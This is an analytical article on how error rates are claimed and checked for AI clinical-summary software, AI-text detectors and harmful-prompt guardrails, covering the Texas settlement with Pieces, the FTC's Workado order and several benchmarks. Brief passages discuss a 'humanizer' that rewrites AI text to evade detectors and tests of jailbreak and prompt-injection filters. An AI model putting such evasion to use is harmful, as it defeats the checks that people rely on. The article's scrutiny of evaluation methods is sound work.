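At every change of shift, hospital staff need a short, correct account of each patient they take over. Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company, sells software that writes these accounts. According to D Magazine, the software processes as many as 6,000 pages of doctors' notes, laboratory results and other data, condenses them to about 150 words and updates the text every two minutes. Staff can use the summary at a handover or add it to the patient's progress note. Houston Methodist, a large Texas hospital group, began using the software in January 2023.

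The product uses a second AI to flag doubtful summaries, which physicians on the company's staff then correct. The doctor treating the patient can also edit the text before it goes into the progress note. A nurse who doubts a summary may have to search thousands of pages to check it, so errors are harder to catch than in a legal brief, where a lawyer can open the cited case.

### From one in 1,000 to one in 100,000

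Pieces Technologies (2023) announced in August that its software had written more than one million summaries for more than 72,000 patients, with a "severe hallucination rate" below one in 1,000. The company said it guaranteed its low rate by contract. Its chief executive, Ruben Amarasingham, said it was on track for less than one severe error per million summaries.

Pieces later advertised a "critical hallucination rate" below 0.001 percent and a "severe hallucination rate" below one in 100,000. The two limits are equal, and both are a hundredth of the 2023 limit. In a million summaries, the 2023 limit allows up to 1,000 severe errors and the later one allows up to 10. By September 2024 the software had written more than 5.4 million summaries, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Texas attorney general, Pieces Technologies settle allegations of inaccurate generative AI advertising*.

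The 2023 announcement also gave the rate in a subheading as "<.001" with no percent sign, which is 0.1 percent if read as a fraction. The later claim used the same digits with a percent sign. A hospital comparing the two could not tell whether the software had improved a hundredfold, the definition of a severe error had narrowed, or the percent sign was a mistake.

D Magazine dropped the word "severe" when it told its readers that, according to Pieces, just 0.1 percent of the summaries had errors, which turned a claim about the worst errors into a claim about all of them. Pieces also compared its rate with studies that found serious factual errors in as many as 10 percent of patients' medical records, but a record that runs to thousands of pages has far more room for an error than a 150-word summary.

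### What it would take to prove the figure

Under the rule of three, evaluators must check about 300,000 summaries and find no severe errors to show with 95 percent confidence that such errors occur less than once in 100,000 summaries. One severe error raises the requirement to about 474,000. The table assumes that a doctor needs ten minutes to check a summary against the record, which is probably generous to the company because some records are long.

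| Claimed rate of severe errors | Summaries to check if none has a severe error | Summaries to check if one does | Doctor's time if none does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 4,700 | 500 hours |
| Below 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 474,000 | 50,000 hours |
| Below 1 in 1 million | 3 million | 4.7 million | 500,000 hours |

One doctor could test the 2023 claim in about three months of full-time work. The later claim would take one doctor 25 years.

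The summaries are also not independent. Pieces wrote about 14 for each patient, and a misleading entry in a patient's record can cause the same mistake in several of them. With 14 summaries per patient and a correlation of 0.1 among them, correcting for this multiplies the required sample by 2.3, from 300,000 to about 690,000 summaries. Testing only one summary per patient would avoid the problem but require 300,000 patients.

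The reading would take a doctor 25 years, which no company would pay for, so Pieces gave most of the work to software. A spokesperson told Healthcare Dive that the company's system picks summaries at random and an "adversarial AI" checks them against the medical record, flagging any that may contain a severe hallucination. A physician then reviews the flagged summaries, decides whether the errors are severe and corrects them. By this description, no physician reads the summaries the AI doesn't flag.

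A rate measured this way leaves out every error the second AI misses. Missing half of them could make a claim of "below one in 100,000" false. Missed errors alone probably could not hide a rate as high as one in 1,000, because the second AI would have to miss 99 of every 100 severe errors. It might still miss some errors for the same reason the first AI made them, for example if both misread the same abbreviation.

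Reading a sample of the passed summaries would show what the second AI misses. But if severe errors are as rare as the company said, physicians would have to read about 100,000 summaries before they could expect to find one, and a lower claimed rate would require an even larger sample.

### The Texas agreement

On September 18, 2024, Texas Attorney General Ken Paxton announced a settlement with Pieces and called it the first of its kind. His office had investigated the company under the state's law against deceptive trade practices. The office said in its press release that it had found Pieces "made deceptive claims" about accuracy, but later in the release it said only that the figures were "likely inaccurate" and may have deceived hospitals. At least four major Texas hospitals were using the products.

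The settlement was an assurance of voluntary compliance, a company's promise to the state without admitting wrongdoing. When Pieces advertises a metric, it must either define the metric and disclose the calculation method or have an independent auditor substantiate the claim. According to The HIPAA Journal's *Texas Attorney General Resolves Investigation of GenAI Healthcare Technology Firm*, it must also give customers documentation of the types of data and models used in training, the intended uses, the known or reasonably knowable risks to patients, and the kinds of misuse that make errors more likely. Pieces must notify its directors and employees of the agreement and submit to monitoring.

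The agreement lasts five years but could end after one. Pieces paid no penalty, although Texas law allows up to $10,000 for each violation, according to the National Law Review.

Under these terms, Pieces could keep advertising a rate below one in 100,000 if the rate was accurate and the company disclosed what it counted as severe and how it had counted errors. A hospital could then do the arithmetic above itself, starting with the number of summaries a physician had read. Disclosure gives less protection to a hospital that signs the contract without asking about these details.

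Pieces denied wrongdoing and said it had stated its hallucination rate accurately. It objected that the press release misrepresented the agreement, which concerned only the reporting of hallucination rates and did not mention product safety. It also told The HIPAA Journal that it had developed its own system for ranking the severity of hallucinations in hospital summaries because no industry-wide system existed. Both objections have some merit, since Texas published no evidence that a summary had harmed a patient and Pieces could not have followed a standard that did not exist.

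Pieces' spokesperson said the company also gave investigators an interview and extensive written documentation of its classification system, evidence and calculations. The attorney general's office did not reply when Healthcare Dive asked how it had conducted the investigation.

The true error rate remained unknown after the settlement. Texas called the company's figure likely inaccurate but did not offer its own. Pieces could believe its figure in good faith and still be wrong if its second AI was missing the errors that would have disproved it.

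### Who decides which errors are severe

The definition of "severe" may affect the reported error rate more than the quality of the checker does. A reviewer who counts only errors likely to kill a patient will report a much lower rate than one who counts any error that could change the treatment. Each seller of note-writing software has set its own definition. Abridge, which sells software that turns doctor-patient conversations into notes, explains that many claims in a note fall on the boundary of "reasonable inferences" because clinical conversations leave room for interpretation.

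*Evaluating Patient Safety Risks in Generative AI* (Bednarczyk, Zaghir and colleagues, 2026) provides a shared scale for scoring errors in AI-written clinical summaries. It adapts a method that engineers use to rank the ways a machine can fail, and lists 14 kinds of failure. Reviewers looked for these failures in 36 discharge summaries, the accounts that hospitals write when patients leave, and scored each failure for how severe it was and how easily a reader would notice it. By the second round, they had reached good agreement on severity. The summaries came from only four patients at the Geneva University Hospitals, far too few to estimate an error rate, but the trial weakens the argument that severity is too subjective for outsiders to check.

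### What doctors found when they read the notes

The most detailed public count of errors comes from a company that sells such software. In *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs*, Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues (2025) had OpenAI's GPT-4 write notes from transcripts of doctors' consultations, most of them mock. They ran 18 experiments with 25 transcripts each, usually changing the instructions or the steps the model followed. Two doctors compared every sentence of each note with the transcript, and a senior clinician settled their disagreements. An error counted as "major" if it could change the patient's diagnosis or treatment if left uncorrected.

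Of the 12,999 sentences in the 450 notes, 191 (1.47 percent) contained hallucinations, 84 of them major. Hospitals use whole notes, and per note that is about 42 hallucinated sentences for every 100 notes, 19 of them major. A seller could truthfully quote either rate for the same product, so a buyer has to ask whether a quoted rate is per sentence or per note.

These totals include some bad configurations. When the model first extracted a list of facts and then wrote the note from that list, it produced 25 major hallucinations in 25 notes, against four for an otherwise similar setup. The two best configurations produced one and two. By the same kind of calculation as the rule of three, one major hallucination in 25 notes is still compatible with a true rate as high as 18 percent. The team picked those two from 18 configurations after seeing the results, and had refined the instructions on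 a small set of transcripts, so both would probably do slightly worse on the next 25 patients.

All seven authors worked for TORTUS, the company whose notes they were improving, but the paper declares no competing interests. This conflict is less worrying than it would be for a bare percentage in an advertisement, because the paper includes the instructions and the error counts, even the embarrassing ones.

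In a 2026 study in *JAMA Network Open*, physicians could use AI drafts when they wrote discharge summaries for real hospital stays. They used some of the AI text in 57 percent of 384 discharges, according to epocrates' *AI hospital summaries used safely, cut physician burnout* (2026). In detailed feedback on 100 drafts, they reported omissions in 25 percent, inaccuracies in 20 percent and hallucinations in 2 percent (Stanford, 2026). They judged 88 of the unedited drafts to have no potential for harm.

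If about 2 percent of Pieces's summaries also contained a hallucination, its advertised rate would require fewer than one in 2,000 of those hallucinations to be severe. Asgari and colleagues rated 44 percent of the hallucinations they found as major. The products, source documents and definitions all differ, and Pieces has physicians correct some of its summaries, so this rough comparison cannot disprove the company's figure. It does show how heavily that figure depends on the definition of "severe".

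Hallucination rates also don't count omissions, so a company could eliminate hallucinations without fixing what its summaries leave out. One physician in the discharge study rated a draft as likely to cause moderate harm. The draft reported that doctors had switched a patient from intravenous to oral antibiotics, but not that the patient had already finished a nine-day course or that the oral drug was a preventive one for an unrelated condition. Someone reading it could think the original infection still needed treatment. Asgari and colleagues also found that omissions were more common than hallucinations, with 286 major omissions and 84 major hallucinations.

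Light editing by doctors does not show that a summary is accurate either. In the 2023 announcement, the chief medical officer of one Houston Methodist hospital cited the low percentage of edits as support for the product. But Becker's Hospital Review's *How NYU Langone is combating ‘automation bias’* describes a pilot at NYU Langone Health, a New York hospital system, in which resident doctors edited a smaller share of the AI-written summaries than of the physician-written ones across 100 admissions. The senior doctors who reviewed the notes nevertheless flagged more inaccuracies in those that began as AI drafts. Automation bias, the tendency to trust polished machine output and overlook its mistakes, would produce this pattern. It could also have affected the physicians in the discharge study, who were judging drafts they could choose to use.

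### Planted errors and natural ones

Doctors are expensive and sometimes overlook errors, so companies want software to do the checking, and that software must also be tested. Natural errors are rare and appear at random, so a tester may have to read hundreds of notes to collect a few dozen. Planting errors takes much less work. One method removes chosen facts from the transcript of a consultation, which leaves summaries with statements the transcript does not support. The tester knows where the errors should be and can measure the detection rate in an afternoon.

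When researchers tested detectors on both planted and natural errors in medical summaries, results on planted errors did not reliably predict results on natural ones. General-purpose detectors also struggled with clinical text. One reason for the mismatch may be that only 43 percent of the hallucinations Asgari and colleagues counted were fabrications, the type that removing a fact imitates best. Another 30 percent were negations, in which the note contradicted something the patient or doctor had said. The rest mixed up unrelated topics or invented a cause for a condition. A detector could learn to notice missing support and still overlook a note that turns "no chest pain" into "chest pain," since the transcript does mention chest pain.

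So for a product like the one Pieces sells, a high score on planted errors cannot substitute for the second AI's missing detection rate.

### Removing 93 percent of the errors a detector finds

TORTUS has since built a system, The Shell, that corrects errors as well as finding them. Automatic verifiers find statements in a note that the consultation does not support. The system then deletes or rewrites each one, and the same verifiers check the result. TORTUS ran it on more than 150,000 real consultations in which the verifiers had found a problem, without changing the notes that clinicians received. TORTUS's *Hardening The Shell* reports that the system removed 92.7 percent of 193,410 detected hallucinations. The share of notes free of hallucinations rose from about a third to 86 percent.

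Testing on real consultations is a strength, but the 92.7 percent is a share of only the hallucinations that the company's own verifiers detected, and nobody knows how many they missed. If they catch a share $D$ of the real errors, the system removes only $0.927 \times D$ of them. That is 74 percent if the verifiers catch four errors in five, and 46 percent if they catch half. A worse detector would not lower the advertised figure, and might raise it if the errors that are easiest to detect are also the easiest to fix.

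False alarms inflate the success rate. When the verifiers wrongly flag a true statement and the system deletes it, the deletion counts as a hallucination removed, even though the patient's note has lost a fact.

Even when The Shell correctly flags an error, it can remove accurate information from the note. TORTUS gives the example of a patient who takes paracetamol "when needed" for headaches, but whose note lists a dose of 500 mg twice a day. In the simplest of its three modes, The Shell deletes the unsupported statement, which may be the note's only mention that the patient takes paracetamol. TORTUS acknowledges that this mode can lose clinical context, and the slower modes try to edit the sentence instead. The company's headline figures do not include a count of omissions.

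The results of the two TORTUS studies are also hard to reconcile. In the mock consultations, doctors found 191 hallucinated sentences in 450 notes, so at most 42 percent of the notes could have contained one. The automatic verifiers flagged at least one in about two thirds of notes from real practice. Real consultations may be messier, or the verifiers may flag statements that a doctor would accept. A doctor would have to read the flagged notes to tell these explanations apart.

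TORTUS also compared itself with three rivals on 50 general practice consultations. In that comparison, 86 percent of its notes were free of hallucinations, compared with 74 percent for the nearest rival. That is a difference of six notes, which chance could easily produce. TORTUS says it applied the same detection criteria to every product. But if those criteria came from its own verifiers, its notes had an advantage, because The Shell had already corrected them until they passed those verifiers' checks.

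The company promises that, in every mode, "no unsupported content makes it into the final note." Its own results contradict this, since about 14,000 of the detected hallucinations remained after correction. It also says its verifiers do not yet reliably detect subtler problems, such as contradictions within a note, events in the wrong order and missing context.

A claim about 86 percent of notes is easier to check than a claim of one in 100,000. Clinicians with no tie to the company could read 300 randomly chosen notes that the verifiers had passed as clean. If they found no unsupported statements, they could estimate by the rule of three that fewer than about 1 percent of the passed notes were bad. TORTUS has a strict policy of not storing patients' notes or transcripts, which protects privacy but makes this check harder. A hospital would probably have to arrange the reading itself, with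 patients' consent and before the transcripts are gone.

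## An AI-text detector advertised as 98 percent accurate

Workado, an Arizona company that sells software for writing marketing copy, advertised its AI-text detector as 98 percent accurate when contradictory results were already on a public website. Nobody outside Pieces could disprove the error rate Pieces claimed, because no published test contradicted it.

Workado, then called Content at Scale AI, offered its AI Content Detector from at least November 2022. Customers pasted in text, and the software marked each sentence red, orange or green depending on how machine-like it seemed. Unlimited use cost $49 a month from September 2023 to August 2024. Workado claimed 98 percent accuracy, sometimes 98.3 percent, on text from ChatGPT, GPT-4, Claude and Bard. It told customers that the training material included blog posts, essays and Wikipedia entries. It also presented false positives as a strength,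 calling the detector "so good, it will even flag human-written text as AI" if the text sounded robotic.

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces the federal law against deceptive advertising, proposed a settlement in April 2025 and issued its complaint and final order on August 21.

### How a detector scores a passage

Many detectors are language models that a developer has retrained for a single job. The model breaks a passage into word fragments and turns each fragment into a list of numbers that reflects its context. In *ai text detector v1.01*, a free detector of this type, the software averages these lists into one list for the whole passage, and a final layer reduces that to a single number, $z$. The formula

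$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

converts $z$ into a score between 0 and 1. A $z$ of 0 gives 0.5, and a $z$ of 3 gives 0.95.

During training, the developer feeds in passages labeled "human" or "AI" and adjusts the model until the AI-written passages score near 1 and the human-written ones near 0. The developer doesn't specify which features to use, so the model learns whatever separates the two groups. The score looks like a probability but may not behave like one on text unlike the training examples.

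### Who ran the tests, and on what text

According to the FTC's *Complaint*, Workado's detector used a free model from Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models. Nicolai Thorer Sivesind and Andreas Bentzen Winje, two students at the Norwegian University of Science and Technology, had made it for a bachelor's thesis on machine-written academic text. They trained it on research abstracts, half written by people and half by ChatGPT. In *Machine-generated text-detection by fine-tuning of language models* (2023), they report 98.2 percent accuracy on such abstracts, close to the 98 percent Workado advertised for text in general.

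The students also tested the model on non-academic text and posted the results. Its best accuracy on a mix of human-written and AI-written passages was 74.5 percent, and it caught only 53.2 percent of the AI-written ones.

| | Research abstracts | Non-academic text |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 98.2% | 74.5% |
| AI-written passages caught | 99.7% | 53.2% |
| Human passages wrongly flagged | about 3% | about 4% |

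The bottom row is calculated from the other two, on the assumption that half the passages in each test were human-written and, for non-academic text, that both published figures come from the same test.

In its April press release, the FTC attributed the low figure to "independent testing," gave 53 percent as the accuracy rate and compared the product to a coin toss. The testers were independent of Workado but had developed the model themselves. They had no reason to make their own work look bad, so the low results are believable. However, the 53 percent is a detection rate, meaning the share of AI text the model caught. A coin toss would also flag half of all human writing, while this model probably flagged about one human passage in 25. Its main fault was missing AI text, which mattered because many of Workado's customers were marketers checking whether their AI-written copy would pass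 as human.

The FTC does not identify the non-academic text. The students list only one non-academic source, a set of introductions to Wikipedia articles paired with versions written by GPT-3, an older OpenAI model, so the tests probably used those. Neither the students nor Workado appears to have tested the model on marketing copy. The model's error rate on the text customers submitted is therefore unknown, although the FTC had good reason to doubt that it was 1.7 percent.

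### Why accuracy fell

Researchers call this problem distribution shift, meaning that a system is used on data that differs from its training data. Suppose ChatGPT's abstracts use certain stock phrases that scientists avoid. A model trained on abstracts can score almost perfectly by relying on those phrases, and then miss an AI-written product description that contains none of them. The calculated figures fit this explanation, since the model could still identify human writing but could no longer identify AI writing.

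The students' other results also point to the training data as the cause. When they trained the same base model, RoBERTa, on Wikipedia introductions, it was 99.8 percent accurate on them, so the architecture could evidently handle the task with the right training examples. Training on both Wikipedia introductions and abstracts only partly solved the problem. That version did very well on Wikipedia, but on abstracts it scored 83 percent on a measure that combines precision and detection rate, compared with 98 percent for the version trained on abstracts alone.

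AI text can differ from a detector's training data in the model that wrote it as well as in its subject. Workado advertised the detector for Claude, Bard and GPT-4, but the students had trained its model only on output from ChatGPT. Even a detector that suits its buyer's material can go out of date as AI companies release new models. *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing* (2026) examines this problem in scientific abstracts, using detectors set to wrongly flag 1 percent of human-written ones.

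### The rule on evidence for advertising claims

Section 5 of the FTC Act prohibits deceptive practices in commerce. A company must have adequate evidence for a performance figure before advertising it, and evidence gathered afterward does not justify the original claim. The FTC therefore did not need to test Workado's product. It alleged that the 98 percent claim was false or misleading, or that Workado lacked adequate evidence when it made the claim.

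Workado's test was competent, but it supported a claim only about research abstracts, not the claim Workado had made about all kinds of writing. Buyers can check for the same mismatch by asking what text the seller tested and comparing it with the text they will submit.

The FTC's *Decision and Order* requires Workado to have "competent and reliable evidence" for any future claim about how well its products detect AI-made text or images. This means tests or other evidence that qualified people, who could be the company's own staff, have gathered and evaluated objectively, using methods their profession accepts as accurate. The evidence must also be extensive and recent enough to support the specific claim.

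Workado must also keep its evidence, including the test data, its reasons for thinking that data suits the expected uses, any steps it took to keep training and test data apart, and any results that contradict its claims. These records would help anyone check a detector, and buyers could use the list as a set of questions. But the order makes the records available only to the FTC.

Workado had to email its subscribers about the settlement. It must file a sworn compliance report one year after the order and annually for three more years. The order lasts 20 years, and each violation can bring a civil penalty of up to $53,088. The company neither admitted nor denied the allegations.

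The order sets no minimum accuracy, so Workado may keep selling a detector that misses half of all AI text if it makes no unsupported claims about the product. The order also imposes no fine or refund. Two advocacy groups, the Electronic Privacy Information Center and the Center for AI and Digital Policy, asked the FTC to require third-party testing. The FTC refused, saying that independent tests could be part of a company's evidence and that the order already dealt with the conduct at issue.

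Customers may never see that evidence. The FTC's *Analysis of Proposed Consent Order To Aid Public Comment* (2025) describes a duty to post a description of the evidence online within a day of making a claim. The final order has no such provision, though one of its definitions still refers to the provision by title. The Texas agreement with Pieces gave the public more, since it required the company to disclose its method or hire an independent auditor.

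The FTC also acted late. Workado had stopped making the claim on its website by about June 2024, ten months before the agency announced the case.

### Detectors that held up in an outside test

Other products did much better in a University of Chicago comparison. For *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, Jabarian and Imas (2025) collected 1,992 passages that people wrote before 2020. About half came from novels, and the rest were news articles, blogs, résumés and reviews of products and restaurants. GPT-4.1, Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash each wrote a matching version of every passage. The economists then ran all the text through three commercial detectors and a free one tuned on output from GPT-2, a much older model.

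The vendors did not control the data, method or publication. Jabarian received funding from two University of Chicago programs and from Google's cloud research program. Google makes one of the four models that generated the AI text, but none of the detectors. Both economists declared no financial conflicts.

The table shows the results when a score of 0.5 or more counts as "AI." The last column gives the range from the model whose writing was easiest to detect to the one whose writing was hardest.

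| Detector | Human passages wrongly flagged | AI passages missed |
|---|---|---|
| Pangram | 0% | 1.3–2.7% |
| OriginalityAI | 0.11% | 2.7–37.3% |
| GPTZero | 0.71% | 0.3–2.9% |
| Free RoBERTa detector | 95.0% | 0.5–1.8% |

The free detector missed almost no AI text because it flagged nearly everything. (This is a different model from the one Workado used, built on the same base.)

Pangram had the lowest rate of false alarms, and its results barely changed when the economists moved the threshold. It also performed best against StealthGPT, a "humanizer" that rewrites AI text to evade detectors. GPTZero missed around half or more of the rewritten passages in most categories, while Pangram still caught nearly all the longer ones.

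Pangram advertises 99.98 percent accuracy, according to Indicator's *What I learned running an adversarial test on an AI text detector*, but the study does not confirm that figure. On an even mix of human and AI text, the rates in the table work out to an accuracy between 98.6 and 99.3 percent. The best detector in the comparison was about as accurate as Workado had claimed its detector was, on a test that covered six kinds of writing.

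Jabarian and Imas also report more favorable error rates, measured at the best threshold for each detector and genre. They chose these thresholds using the same passages they scored. For Pangram, the best threshold was 0.002 for restaurant reviews and 1.0 for novels. A buyer could not know such values in advance, so the results at the fixed threshold are the better guide.

One study suggests that buyers first decide what false-positive rate they can tolerate, then adjust each detector to stay under it and compare how much AI text each one misses. This avoids comparing a strict detector with a lenient one, but it works only if the sample is large enough. The strictest limit in the study was 0.01 percent, and a single false positive in 1,992 passages is already 0.05 percent.

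### What the rates mean for 10,000 honest essays

If a university ran 10,000 essays through a detector and students had written all of them without AI, every flag would be a false accusation. The expected number of flags is 10,000 times the detector's false-positive rate. That comes to 71 essays at GPTZero's rate in the Chicago study and 11 at OriginalityAI's. It would be up to 50 at the 0.5 percent limit that Jabarian and Imas treat as strict, and about 420 at the rate calculated above for Workado's model.

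Pangram made no errors on 1,992 passages, but by the rule of three, its true error rate could still be as high as 0.15 percent, or 15 essays in 10,000.

If 500 AI-written essays were submitted along with the honest ones, Workado's model would correctly flag 266 of them and wrongly flag 420 honest essays, so most of the flagged students would be innocent. GPTZero missed at most 2.9 percent of the AI passages, so it would correctly flag at least 485 of the AI-written essays. It would also wrongly flag 71 honest ones, so about seven in eight of its flags would be correct.

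A student's risk of being falsely flagged grows with each essay. At a false positive rate of 0.71 percent, an honest student who submits 40 essays over a degree has about a one in four chance of at least one false flag, if the errors are independent. They probably aren't, because a student whose natural style resembles AI writing may trigger the detector repeatedly. Fewer students would then be accused, but some would be accused several times, and a disciplinary panel could mistake the repetition for proof.

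The Chicago passages included no student essays, so applying these rates to a university means generalizing from one kind of text to another, as Workado did. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) provides better evidence. It tested GPTZero and Pangram on real admissions essays written before ChatGPT's release, and both very rarely labeled one as AI-written. GPTZero's rate rose about tenfold when "mixed" verdicts counted as AI use and the required confidence was lower. The rate per applicant was higher than the rate per essay, because each additional essay is another chance for a false positive.

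A "mixed" verdict matters because many students use AI for small corrections. *Almost AI, Almost Human* (2025) tested detectors on human-written texts with extremely minor AI edits. Pangram flagged 43 percent of them and GPTZero 65 percent. Whether those flags are errors depends on the university's rules. Where students may use a grammar tool, these flags are false accusations, and a false-positive rate measured on unedited human writing does not count them. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026) notes that a single score does not separate AI-assisted from fully AI-written prose.

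A flag is also hard to check, because an honest student has no document that proves who wrote the essay. Drafts and an interview may help. A second detector is weaker evidence, since it may make the same mistake.

### US enforcement in late 2026

On December 22, 2025, the FTC set aside another of its AI orders, for reasons that do not apply to Workado's. The 2024 order had barred Rytr, a seller of AI writing tools, from providing a service that the agency said could help users write false reviews. According to Inside Privacy's *FTC Sets Aside Rytr Final Order*, the agency concluded that the alleged facts did not violate Section 5 and that the order burdened innovation, contrary to the Trump administration's AI Action Plan.

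Unlike the Rytr case, which concerned what customers might do with a tool, the Workado case concerned the seller's claims about its tool. According to Wiggin and Dana's *FTC Sets Aside Rytr LLC Final Order*, the FTC said when it dropped the Rytr order that it would still pursue those who "deceive consumers about the capabilities of their generative AI."

The FTC's *Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), proposed on July 1, concerns companies that secretly steer their AI systems away from the answers users reasonably expect, perhaps for ideological reasons or to comply with a state law. It has little to do with error rates, whereas accuracy in the Workado case meant the measured share of correct verdicts. Hallucinations that result from technical limits do not by themselves raise Section 5 concerns, according to Mondaq's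 *The FTC's Proposed Policy Statement Concerning The Suppression Of Accuracy* (2026).

The proposed statement would therefore not cover a detector that misses half of all AI text because of poor training data, but it might cover one that its maker had secretly adjusted to favor certain writers, even if the detector's overall error rate were low. The statement would not be binding law, and groups including the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights organization, oppose it. EFF (2026) argues that the statement would violate the First Amendment by making the agency the judge of which AI outputs are accurate enough.

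The older rule on evidence still covers a vendor that advertises a false error rate. Bryan Cave Leighton Paisner's *CTRL + ALT + DECEIVE?* (2026) notes that the only enforcement case the FTC cites in the proposed statement is of this traditional kind, against a company that exaggerated how well its conversational AI could replace human workers.

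## Filters for harmful prompts compared by outside researchers

A guardrail works much like the AI-text detectors in the Chicago comparison, but it checks for harmful content instead of AI-written text. A company with a public chatbot may run every customer message through one guardrail and every reply through another.

Buyers can filter harmful prompts with a dedicated classifier, which developers train on labeled examples for this one job. Many of these classifiers are small enough to run on the buyer's own hardware. Examples include Meta's Llama Guard, Google's ShieldGemma and Lakera Guard, which the security company Lakera sells as an online service. Buyers can instead ask a general model, such as OpenAI's GPT-5.4 or Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, whether a message is harmful. A general model needs no special training and may understand an unusual request better, but it usually takes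 longer to answer.

Filters also differ in what they detect. Content moderation filters flag harmful requests or replies, while jailbreak and prompt-injection detectors flag attempts to manipulate the model. A filter can be excellent at one task and poor at another.

### Comparisons that sellers publish

Several sellers have published comparisons that their own products win. Guardrails AI, which makes filters, released its *AI Guardrails Index* in February 2025, covering more than 20 products in six categories, including jailbreaks, hallucinations and leaks of personal data. The company told customers in *Introducing the AI Guardrails Index* (2025) that it had "emerged as a top performer across multiple benchmarks." Its own tool leads the hallucination category with a score of 0.766, but a tool from Bespoke Labs scored 0.752 and answered in about a sixth of the time. Guardrails AI says it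 has released its data and code, so a rival could check the result.

The Beijing company Caizhi Tech compared its DKnownAI Guard with filters from Amazon, Microsoft and Lakera. In *A Comparative Evaluation of AI Agent Security Guardrails*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) drew 1,018 items from eight public collections of harmful prompts and relabeled each by hand, judging 852 harmful and 166 harmless.

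| Filter | Harmful items caught, of 852 | Harmless items wrongly blocked, of 166 |
|---|---|---|
| DKnownAI Guard | 822 (96.5%) | 16 (9.6%) |
| Lakera Guard | 812 (95.3%) | 21 (12.7%) |
| AWS Bedrock Guardrails | 743 (87.2%) | 17 (10.2%) |
| Azure Content Safety | 715 (83.9%) | 24 (14.5%) |

DKnownAI Guard ranks first on both harmful and harmless items, but it correctly classified just one more harmless item than Amazon's filter and ten more harmful items than Lakera's. The team at the company behind DKnownAI Guard decided which items were harmless, and all 166 came from collections whose makers had labeled them harmful. Li and colleagues acknowledge that such borderline items cause far more false positives than ordinary prompts do. The test therefore cannot show how often any of the four filters would block an ordinary customer.

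The team also chose the settings for its rivals' filters. It counted a prompt as blocked by Lakera Guard only when the result was high-confidence, but as blocked by Azure whenever any harm category scored above zero.

Amazon's filter shows how much such choices matter. It caught 87 percent of the harmful items in the DKnownAI comparison. On another leaderboard, *Comprehensive benchmark for prompt injection detection across languages*, it caught 5.7 percent of attacks, and a filter from GuardionAI came first. That test covered only prompt injection, in several languages, so both figures could be accurate. A buyer who saw only one would badly misjudge the product. According to Mozilla's documentation for its own guardrail software, *Benchmarks & Model Cards*, two scores are comparable only if the tests behind them match, down to the version of the dataset.

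Fiddler AI, another seller, also ranked its own product first. Its *2025 benchmarks report* describes the company's filter as the "fastest, most cost-effective, and secure" and those of Amazon and Microsoft as "middle of the pack." Even if these sellers all tested honestly, a company whose product came third would have had little reason to publish the result.

Sellers also advertise error rates without a comparison. Lakera claims a false-positive rate of 0.16 percent for Lakera Guard, but its home page, *The leading security platform to secure your AI future*, gives a "production false positive rate" of 0.01 percent. In a post about tuning the filter to each customer's application, Lakera reports rates "as low as 0.1-0.2%." The home page also carries praise from Dropbox, a customer that has an interest in Lakera's success. Dropbox writes in *How we use Lakera Guard to secure our LLMs* that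 it has "invested in its continued success."

Some sellers recognize the problem. In *Gate AI*, Goehausen and Sousa (2026) criticize published tests that hide the threshold or pick a new one for each dataset. They used one threshold across 16 public datasets and capped false positives at 1 percent. They say users start to ignore alarms above roughly that rate. Before comparing their filter with a rival's, they adjusted their own threshold to match the rival's published false-positive rate.

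Even so, their headline measure, F1, is hard to interpret. It combines precision and detection rate in one number, and because about 73 percent of their prompts are attacks, a filter that flagged everything would score 84 percent.

### GuardBench, from a public body

Researchers at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre built GuardBench from 40 datasets, five of them new, and tested filters in English, French, German, Italian and Spanish. According to *IBM's safety checkers top a new AI benchmark*, from IBM Research, IBM's Granite Guardian models took six of the top ten places. IBM's best models scored 86 and 85 percent, and the best model from Nvidia or Meta scored 82 percent.

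IBM announced the result but did not choose the data, so the lead is better evidence than a lead on IBM's own test would be. However, 35 of the 40 datasets already existed, and any developer could have trained a filter on them. The average over 40 datasets is also weak evidence of how well a filter detects any one kind of harm.

### How the BELLS-O team built its test

Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia (2026), in *BELLS-O*, tested 33 systems from 17 developers, including dedicated classifiers and general models. They published the study in June and revised it in November. They measured each system's detection rate, false-positive rate, response time and cost.

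The researchers worked through the Supervised Program for Alignment Research with the Centre pour la Sécurité de l'IA, a French AI safety organization. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, gave them a grant. They declare no competing interests. They have released their code, and other researchers can apply for access to the datasets.

The main content moderation test has 1,100 harmful prompts and 300 harmless everyday requests. The harmful prompts cover 11 categories, such as self-harm, cyberattacks and privacy violations, with 100 prompts in each. The team wrote 300 of them by hand, took 420 from existing collections and generated the other 380 with an "uncensored" model, which does not refuse harmful requests. Two of the researchers approved every prompt in the test as clearly harmful or clearly harmless.

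A second test used an uncensored model's replies to 1,000 harmful prompts and 300 harmless ones. The researchers checked all of the harmless replies but only a fifth of the harmful ones.

For jailbreaks, the team used four collections with 17,104 harmful prompts and 1,945 harmless ones. Many are variants of one another. One collection contains 8,233 harmful prompts built from just ten requests, and Waibl and colleagues estimate that this clustering makes them equivalent to about 155 independent prompts, roughly 53 times fewer. All 836 harmless prompts in the same collection contain a single harmless sentence. The prompt-injection test uses two public collections with 462 attacks and 1,766 harmless items.

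Waibl and colleagues ran the content moderation tests five times for nearly every system, and the results barely changed between runs. They ran the jailbreak and prompt-injection tests only once, assuming those results would be as stable. They acknowledge that this assumption may be wrong, because manipulated prompts tend to score closer to a filter's threshold.

### Results on harmful requests

The table shows eight of the 24 systems that took the test on prompts.

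| System | Type | Harmful prompts caught | Harmless prompts wrongly blocked | Seconds per prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-Gen-8B (strict mode) | Dedicated | 94.9% | 0.0% | 0.19 |
| gpt-oss-120b | General | 93.5% | 0.3% | 0.72 |
| Granite Guardian 3.3 8B | Dedicated | 93.1% | 0.3% | 0.19 |
| Ministral 3B | General | 92.9% | 1.7% | 0.43 |
| Lakera Guard (default) | Dedicated | 89.6% | 20.3% | 0.21 |
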